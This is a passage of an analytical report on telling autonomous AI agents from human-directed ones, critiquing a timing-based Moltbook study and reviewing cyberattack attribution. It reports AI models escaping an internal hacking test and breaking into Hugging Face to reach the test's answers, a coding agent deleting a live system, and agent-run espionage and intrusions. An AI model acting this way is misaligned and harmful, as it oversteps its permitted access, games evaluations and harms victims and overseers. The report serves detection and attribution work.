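The data cover Moltbook's first two weeks and contain 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Li calculated the CoV from posts alone, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and only for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

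| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li had no ground truth to check these labels against, so their accuracy is unknown. The study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and Li warns that errors may remain.

The results also changed a lot between versions. In Li's first version, dated 7 February, 26.5% of accounts were autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. That version covered fewer days and required only three posts, which leaves two gaps to compare. An account near the minimum number of posts can easily look autonomous by chance. If an account posts three times at random moments, the probability that its two gaps are similar enough to look autonomous is between 35% and 50%, depending on which standard formula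 is used for the standard deviation. With five posts, the probability is still 13% to 20%. These probabilities and the worked examples that follow are this report's calculations, not Li's.

### How a scheduled agent can look human

An agent that wakes on a schedule doesn't necessarily post on one. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, depending on whether it finds anything worth writing about. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

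*CoV = √(1 − p)*

The CoV is below 0.5 only if *p*, the probability that the agent posts at a given wake-up, is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, which Li counts as ambiguous, even if nobody has intervened since its owner set it up. Selective posting alone can't push the CoV above 1, so it would put autonomous agents in the ambiguous group without making them look human-influenced.

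A single long interruption can make a regular agent look human-influenced. Suppose 49 of the 50 gaps between an agent's posts are exactly four hours, and the other is 48 hours because the owner switched off the computer for a weekend. The average gap is 4.88 hours, the standard deviation is 6.16 hours and the CoV is about 1.26, so Li's rule would label the agent human-influenced.

Moltbook itself caused such a gap when a security breach forced it offline, for about 44 hours according to Li. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second as probable duplicates, but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, even an agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, except for one 48-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.11. No agent posting every four hours could then have counted as autonomous if it posted both before and after the shutdown.

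Li's analysis of shorter periods fits this explanation. The share of accounts that looked autonomous was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, just after the restart, and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. Li notes that accounts tend to look more regular over short periods, which probably also explains part of the difference.

The platform also changed the schedule during the study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the recommended interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours before the change and 80 gaps of half an hour after it would have a mean gap of 1.2 hours, a standard deviation of 1.4 hours and a CoV of 1.17. It would be classified as human-influenced even though it followed the platform's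 instructions throughout.

Li's rule can just as easily misclassify a human-directed account as autonomous. If an owner schedules the same advertisement every four hours, the account's CoV will be near zero, and the rule would classify it as autonomous. Li accepts that owners could imitate the heartbeat but argues that keeping it up would take sustained effort. That is true for someone posting by hand, but almost any computer can run a command every four hours.

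Among the busiest accounts, irregular timing is a sign of software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular gaps, with a CoV above 0.7, in 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their 40-day study. Yet the typical gap for each agent was under four minutes, because these agents work in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The most active one produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them. These figures include comments, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's.

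### Does the shutdown validate the method?

Li relies mainly on the shutdown for validation. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li expected agents under close human control to return sooner. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all accounts.

This comparison is close to circular. If an account posted before the shutdown and again soon after it, the shutdown counts as one very long gap between posts, which raises the account's CoV whether or not a human directed it. Accounts that posted only before or only after the shutdown have no such gap. Early returners should therefore look more irregular than the average account even if their owners never told them what to write.

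The 36.9% is also out of date. It matches the 36.8% in Li's first version, but the later version classes 54.8% of accounts as irregular. Using the newer figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. Since every owner had to reconnect by hand, a quick return shows only that the owner was paying attention. Owners who like to watch their agents act autonomously might be the first to notice that they have stopped.

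Li also gives two incompatible accounts of who returned first. In one passage, human-operated accounts returned first because scheduled agents had to wait for their owners. In another, which explains the 47.9% figure, scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before people did. Both percentages could be correct, since they cover different periods. But the order of return can't be evidence for the method if either order would have confirmed it.

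Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The times in Li's methods section, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date in the introduction, would make it about 44 hours. Either way, the site should have had no activity on 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around the same date. If the site was partly running, some agents had shorter gaps than in the examples above, and the shutdown was not the clean natural experiment that Li describes.

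Li's other checks do not support the method. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to belong to Twitter users with no followers (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular accounts) and scored higher for promotional and similar content. Li argued that if timing were only random variation, it would be unrelated to content or ownership. In the later version, which used more data, timing was no longer related to either. Li now takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership measure different aspects of human involvement. That may be right, particularly since the later version scored content with a cruder method, but by the first version's reasoning the result counts against the timing measure.

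### Tracing the viral themes

Li's most quoted finding is that people were behind the posts that made headlines. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked the timing of that account's activity, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li judged that a theme probably came from people if its first account had a CoV above 1 or if its share of content fell by at least half after the shutdown.

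| Theme | First account's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | human |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Hostility to humans | ambiguous | 7.2-fold | human |
| Talk of "my human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | unknown | 1.6-fold | unclear |

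None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first accounts could be classified. About 85% of all classified accounts fall outside the autonomous group, so all four would fall outside it about 52% of the time even if an account's timing had nothing to do with whether it starts a theme.

The falls in popularity are weak evidence too. Talk of "my human" fell nearly fourfold, yet Li attributes such talk to the platform, whose instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A large fall therefore need not mean that people stopped prompting. Interest in a topic can also fade over time. When Li extended the data from 5 to 10 February, the fall in hostile posts grew from threefold to sevenfold, as one would expect if interest kept fading.

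The keyword search may not have found the real origins either. It counted any post containing "humans are" as hostile and any post containing "existence" as being about consciousness. The first match for consciousness came at 19:25 on 28 January. In the dataset used in *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), Moltbook's seventh post appeared more than an hour later. If that dataset is complete, the supposed origin of the consciousness theme was one of the site's first six posts, and it can't explain why almost 15,000 more followed.

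People may well have staged much of what went viral. The fake screenshots and the open database are good reasons to think so, and neither depends on the CoV.

### Can anyone classify a single post?

If Zerhoudi and colleagues are right, no method of this kind can settle whether a particular post was autonomous. As described earlier, they conjecture in *Behind the Prompt* that a private instruction could have produced any post an agent makes. The instruction could just name a topic, a community's style and an approximate time, without dictating the text.

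Even when an owner could have instructed an agent, it can be unlikely that they did. Suppose an agent leaves 60 bland comments between two and five in the morning, each on whatever was at the top of the page. Its owner could have dictated them all, but hardly anyone would bother. If the agent instead advertises a cryptocurrency that its owner launched that afternoon, an instruction is the more natural explanation. Suppose instructed agents post such advertisements 20 times as often as agents left alone. If the odds that the owner was involved were even before the advertisement, they are 20 to 1 after it.

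But the figure of 20 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Zerhoudi and colleagues allow owners to give any instruction, so a researcher can't tell from public posts alone how often directed agents do any particular thing. The researcher must either assume something about owners, as Li does in supposing that they prompt at irregular times, or observe some of them. The conjecture is much more convincing as an objection to classifiers that rely only on public data than as a claim that every post is equally hard to classify.

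A controlled experiment, which Li also recommends, could supply the missing rates. Researchers could run a few hundred agents on a forum, have volunteers direct half of them and leave the rest alone, then check how well timing or wording separates the two groups. The results would apply outside the experiment only if real owners behave like the volunteers.

Zerhoudi and colleagues think groups of accounts can still differ in measurable ways. They scored accounts on karma (the site's reputation points), verified email, links to an owner, and two ratios involving followers and comments. Accounts in the top 40% posted less regularly than those in the bottom 40%. By Li's standard, the higher-scoring accounts would therefore look more human-influenced. But the scores don't measure autonomy, so this difference can't show which interpretation of irregular timing is right.

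They also searched the posts for private information, such as passwords, locations or the owner's identity, and about 27% appeared to contain some. They treat this as a possible sign of human direction, but an agent could also leak such details by itself, and a human could have directed a post that contains none.

### Replies faster than a person could give

The argument has one exception, for agents that react to unexpected events. Suppose news breaks at 14:00:00 and an agent posts an accurate summary of it eight seconds later. The owner is very unlikely to have sent a new instruction, because in those eight seconds they would have had to read the news, decide what to say and send the instruction, and the agent would have had to write the post.

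A fast response doesn't rule out an older instruction, though. The owner may have told the agent weeks before to comment on all news about a certain company and always to defend it. The owner would then have chosen the subject and the opinion, leaving the wording to the agent.

A fast reply suggests an autonomous agent only if it also responds to what happened, since a script that writes "Great post!" under everything is just as fast without deciding anything. *Form Without Function* reports a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment, among posts that received one. But the comments shared very little vocabulary with the posts they answered, about 3% by one of the paper's figures and 0.7% by another.

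Lewis used posting speed to identify three agents that, in Lewis's view, humans could not have been controlling. One of them, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. That is about 1,400 characters a second, too fast for anyone to have typed it in that time. But software can prepare several comments and submit them together, and an owner may have asked for them. The gap therefore shows that software posted the comments, but not that Dominus acted without human direction. Lewis acknowledges that the timing of Dominus's early post about whether it was conscious does not show whether that post was automated.

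Lewis also argues from what the agents knew. Some described Moltbook accurately before 5 February, when no major model could have had the site in its training data, so they must have learned about it while running. This means they weren't only repeating their training, but they could have learned about the site from their owners' instructions.

Timing is more informative when it connects several accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those in Li's initial data, and nearly all of their comments with a readable date came on 5 February. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents are unlikely to do this by chance, so a shared script is the obvious explanation. Li first concluded that one person ran all four accounts, then found that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts and allowed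 that there might be several operators. A language model can easily vary its wording, so the variety is weak evidence of how many operators there were. Li regards these accounts as a human manipulation campaign despite their mechanical timing, so regular timing can be a poor sign of autonomy.

### Moltbook after February

Moltbook kept running after 6 February, although Li wrote that it had largely wound down by then. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1.3 million posts from about 120,000 accounts by 9 March. But of the accounts with at least five posts or comments, 93% had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended.

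The archived instruction files gave Zerhoudi and colleagues several known dates at which to look for changes in behaviour, as in a Chow test. After limits on new agents' first day took effect on 8 February, their average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. Such limits would also restrict people posting by hand, so the fall is weak evidence about autonomy.

A change around 1 March is more revealing because it was only advice. In its new instructions, the platform told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. This suggests that many accounts were following the platform's file without a person deciding on each post. However, daily posts had more than doubled after another change on 25 February, and only four days of data follow the new advice, so the fall might be the end of that surge.

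To keep people out, the platform had also begun on 25 February to require agents to solve a puzzle before a post became public. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, although the platform relaxed its rules on following other accounts at the same time. A person can have a language model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like. Even a perfect puzzle would test only whether software took part, not whether it acted autonomously.

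Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March. Later research has mostly set aside the question of who directs the agents. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity was concentrated in a few accounts and attention to posts faded with time, much as on human forums. Overall patterns like these would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a site's users are people or agents.

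Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts from April and May. They say they could not verify that all the accounts were non-human. They looked for posts that spoke for AI agents as a group, for example about agents' rights or threats to them. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in their main analysis wrote any such posts, and two accounts wrote 44% of them. A sentiment that seems shared across the community may therefore come from two accounts, in which case it matters a great deal whether someone is instructing them.

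Meta's records could help with that, but probably not enough. Meta can see when an account connects and what it posts. But the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's character is on the owner's computer or rented server, and the conversation in which the owner tells the agent what to write is often there too.

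## Cyberattacks: what evidence has shown that an AI agent was at work

Cyberattack investigators sometimes get process evidence that researchers studying Moltbook lacked, such as the attacker's own files or the account history at the company that supplied the model. They need it because the outcome of an attack rarely shows who or what carried it out. If our kettle shop discovers that its customer list was copied over the weekend, the loss is the same whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent copied it.

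### The provider's records

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic could see this because the attackers used accounts on its service. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code as the "execution backbone" of the campaign. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

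Logs like these are the best evidence of autonomy, because they contain both the person's instructions and the agent's responses. None of the thirty targets could have worked out Anthropic's percentages from the break-ins alone. Outsiders can't easily check the figures because Anthropic holds the logs, and Anthropic also sells the product whose abilities it was describing.

### Hugging Face's correct guess

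The best test of what a victim can tell without such logs came in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, on 11 July. The company shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had already blamed an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it.

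On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. They had escaped from an internal test of 898 hacking problems and reached the Hugging Face database that held the solutions.

Hugging Face had therefore concluded that an agent was responsible before OpenAI confirmed it. This is encouraging, but one correct attribution can't establish a false-positive rate, and nobody has counted how often victims blame an agent for a human break-in.

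Forrester, a consultancy, attributes the correct diagnosis to the massive scale of the activity and the operational decisions the models made. The agent system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records. The stolen credentials and compromised datasets would not have been enough. Hugging Face also needed a record of what the intruder did at each step. (The company's detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared six days after OpenAI's confirmation, so the earlier disclosure is the fairer test.)

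Hugging Face could not identify OpenAI from its own records because, as Chocron and colleagues explain, the attack traffic gave it no standard way to find the responsible company. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Investigators also needed OpenAI's records to establish that no person had directed the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report on the incident goes back to May, when agents in its test systems had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways, which no victim could have known.

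### Recovered tools

In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises the evidence from Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Investigators had the code of a system they named exploit_agent, a configuration file, and a server with data from victims, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The code linked several AI agents that could look for software flaws and act on them automatically.

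Recovered code shows what a system could do, and the victims' data suggests that somebody used it. Code is weaker evidence that nobody intervened during a particular attack. The configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for paid model services, so the designers expected a person to set the system up. Google's claim covers the work from finding a flaw to breaking in, and even if it is right, people still chose to build and run the system. The comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

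Google also described an earlier case from 2026. According to CyberInsider, the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and predefined agent instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole operation took less than six hours. The prompt and instructions are better evidence of autonomy than the operation's speed, because they can show which decisions the attacker left to the agents.

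Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) identifies the software in another case as Cairn, an open-source agent framework. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its title calls the AI autonomous, but EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that human operators ran the campaign's 25 operations. Both descriptions may be accurate if people started each operation and agents carried out the steps.

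The operations targeted at least 19 organisations, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10 of them. It could not link every operation to a target. Unit 42 had therefore probably seen records from the attackers' side, since it would have known the targets if it had started from the victims. Google also observed Cairn in activity aimed at other organisations. Anybody can download the framework, so its presence shows what kind of software was used but not who ran it.

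### Traces on victims' systems

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes a separate set of cases that Unit 42 tracked. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten campaigns between July and September. In every one, the intruder's commands had neat section headers and unusually detailed comments. In more than half, the scripts also contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why.

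This is good evidence that a language model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that an agent chose them. A person who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it unchanged could leave the same headers. Notes that respond to the previous command's result are stronger evidence of an agent, as are quick changes of approach after a failure, which the agents also made.

The finding that every campaign had headers may be partly circular. If investigators look for agents by searching for headers, all the campaigns they find will have them. To calculate a likelihood ratio, Unit 42 would also have to count headers in break-ins that it knows people carried out by hand.

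In the campaigns that used agents, a person provided the first access and chose the targets, and the agent worked out the steps. The Jerusalem Post's *AI attacks can be 1600% faster than humans* reports Unit 42's view that people still drive most attacks.

### Speed and volume

The percentage in that headline comes from the typical gap between commands, which was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. The newspaper also says that agents entered more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, "or one every 1.4 seconds", but 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 10.5 seconds. The 1.4 seconds is a median, so a minority of long pauses could make the average much higher. If both figures describe the same activity, the agent worked in bursts, much like the busiest accounts on Moltbook.

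A gap of 1.4 seconds makes it unlikely that a person typed each command, but an ordinary script without AI can be much faster. The comparison also depends on how the investigators decided when a person was in control, because if they judged that by speed, the two medians were bound to differ.

The total length of an attack is even weaker evidence that an AI agent was involved. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports Unit 42's statement that agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in a day. But "weeks" is an estimate of how long people would have needed, and a well-prepared human team might also be quick.

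The number of targets doesn't reliably show whether an agent was involved or how many people took part. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Investigators with only a list of victims might have blamed a team. A large number of targets can also make an attack look more harmful than it was. IT Brew describes a campaign that used both autonomous and manual methods to try to exploit more than 460 targets, but Unit 42 could confirm that it succeeded against only three.

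John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that we can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If so, AI is involved in nearly every attack, and an investigator hardly needs evidence of it. The useful base rate would be the share of attacks in which an agent chose its own steps, which nobody knows.

### Counting software flaws

Counts of software flaws are closer to pure outcome data. Chocron and colleagues report that submissions to CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year.

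The total number of flaws doesn't show whether a person or an AI found each one, so an outsider who suspects AI has to rely mainly on timing, as in a break test. The earlier growth makes this harder, because part of any new increase would probably have happened anyway.

In a hypothetical case, the catalogue gains 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and a security firm credits most of the increase to AI. If the earlier growth rate of 29% had continued, the second total would have been about 65,000. The earlier trend accounts for about 30% of the increase, which leaves about 70% for AI and anything else that was new that year.

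The firm can be right only if those other causes are fairly small. There are at least three to rule out:

- **Reporting rules.** If a software company used to list 50 fixes under one number and now gives each its own, the count rises by 49 although nobody has found anything new.
- **More searchers.** Bigger rewards or more publicity could bring more people into the search. Many of them will use AI, so the question is how much they would have found without it. That is an attribution question of the kind Dawid and Musio describe, and a count of flaws can't settle it.
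- **Backlogs.** Flaws that people find in one year may not enter the catalogue until the next. The best-known backlog is a different one. NIST, the US standards agency, adds details to flaws that are already in the catalogue. It processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. That delay would distort a count of fully described flaws but not a count of catalogue entries.

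A survey would be more informative than a longer series of counts. If the firm asked the finders of 400 randomly chosen flaws from the year how they had found them, it could estimate AI's share to within about five percentage points, provided nearly everybody answered truthfully.

More discoveries need not mean more harm, since a flaw that a friendly researcher reports may be fixed before anybody uses it. But if attackers exploit the same share of flaws as the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too. If they exploited 1% in both years of the example, that number would rise from 500 to 1,000. If AI had found only flaws that attackers ignored, the share would have fallen by half. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because one flaw might let attackers into a single shop and another into thousands of companies.

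Google's figures point to more exploitation. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. The real odds are less extreme, because August may have been singled out only for being the highest month, and one attacker may use several flaws together. The increase also does not show that agents exploited the flaws.

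Some counts can rise with almost no harm. After software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Google infers that AI probably wrote them.

### Fourteen experts and twelve traces

In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues published a list of 12 observable traces that might help outsiders detect AI operating outside human control. They based it partly on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber defence and human rights investigations. They rated five traces as highly valuable for detection and six as moderately valuable. They gave a low rating only to continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up, which they considered easy to mimic.

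The specialists had the most confidence in network traffic to the companies that run AI models. An agent that uses a hosted model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. But much ordinary software contacts them too, so the traffic is suspicious mainly on a machine where there is no reason to use a model. An agent that runs its model locally produces no such traffic.

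These ratings are expert judgments. Bollinger and colleagues say they could not validate their frameworks because nobody had yet confirmed a real incident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face 18 days after the date on the study. Hugging Face recognised the agent partly by its decisions, although Bollinger and colleagues had rated unusual decision-making as only moderately valuable. One case is not enough to revise the ratings, but confirmed incidents like this are needed to test them.

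Some incidents don't look like attacks. Bollinger and colleagues describe one from December 2025, in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine repair. The agent decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers would have experienced the same outage if an engineer had made the mistake.

Evidence will improve only if the teams that stop attacks record whether AI took part, and a team handling an emergency has little reason to do so. Without such records, cyber investigators have no equivalent of Regan's collection of honest chess games against which to test a marker.

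A field for AI agent involvement on incident forms would help if it separated "no agent" from "not checked". Recording unchecked incidents as "no agent" would hide the uncertainty and could make agents look rarer than they are.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to the account behind it. A victim can see what an agent does but not whose account it uses. The vendor that hosts the model can see the account and the calls to the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The basic version of their method connects the two:

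1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent reads the text.
3. It asks vendors to search their logs for the text within a narrow period around that time.
4. A vendor that finds a match identifies the session and the account.

Suppose an agent floods the kettle shop with false refund claims. The shop could include an invented reference in its reply, such as the paper's example, RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent passes the reply to a hosted model, the reference will appear in the model vendor's log next to an account.

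An accidental match is very unlikely. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Even if a million other calls in the same period each contained a random reference in this format, the chance that any of them matched would be about 1 in 2,200. As with the hidden instructions in the ICML papers, investigators can work out the false-positive rate in advance. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the agent's operator is not trying to avoid it.

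The method doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own computers. It also needs the agent to still be active, but a victim usually wants to shut an intruder out as soon as possible, as Hugging Face did after two days. Finally, it depends on the vendor keeping adequate logs and searching them honestly.

A match identifies an account, which somebody may have stolen, and doesn't by itself show what the account holder wanted. The session's log can help show this because it includes the operator's instructions to the model. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from several organisations, but they doubt that such slow work can keep up with the number of incidents agents will cause.

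### The agent's own files

The agent's computer may hold an even fuller record. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, the program that runs most agents on Moltbook. They installed it on a test machine and copied the disk after each action. Comparing successive copies showed which files each action had changed.

The most useful files were the session transcripts, which record conversations, the model's written reasoning and every tool call. Other files list the agent's scheduled tasks and log each run. An investigator with one agent's files could check whether its owner had sent an instruction shortly before a disputed Moltbook post or a scheduled task had started the agent. This could settle what prompted the post, which nobody can determine from the agent's public posts.

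Gruber and Hilgert want to separate what an agent did from what its user "requested, knew, or intended". The files are better evidence of requests than of knowledge or intentions. Suppose the owner of the kettle shop tells an agent to find more customers, and it breaks into a rival's mailing list. The transcript would show the instruction and the break-in, but not whether the owner expected it. OpenClaw can hold risky actions until the owner approves them, and proof that the owner approved the break-in would be much stronger evidence that they knew about it.

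Investigators can't fully check their interpretation of the evidence by running the agent again and comparing the traces, as they often can with ordinary software. An agent given identical inputs may choose different tools and leave different traces, so failing to reproduce a break-in doesn't rule out the agent's involvement.

They also need access to the computer, which usually requires the owner's cooperation or a legal order, and some of the evidence may exist only in the vendor's logs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both ran the agents and supplied the models, which probably helped it identify them within ten days of the break-in.
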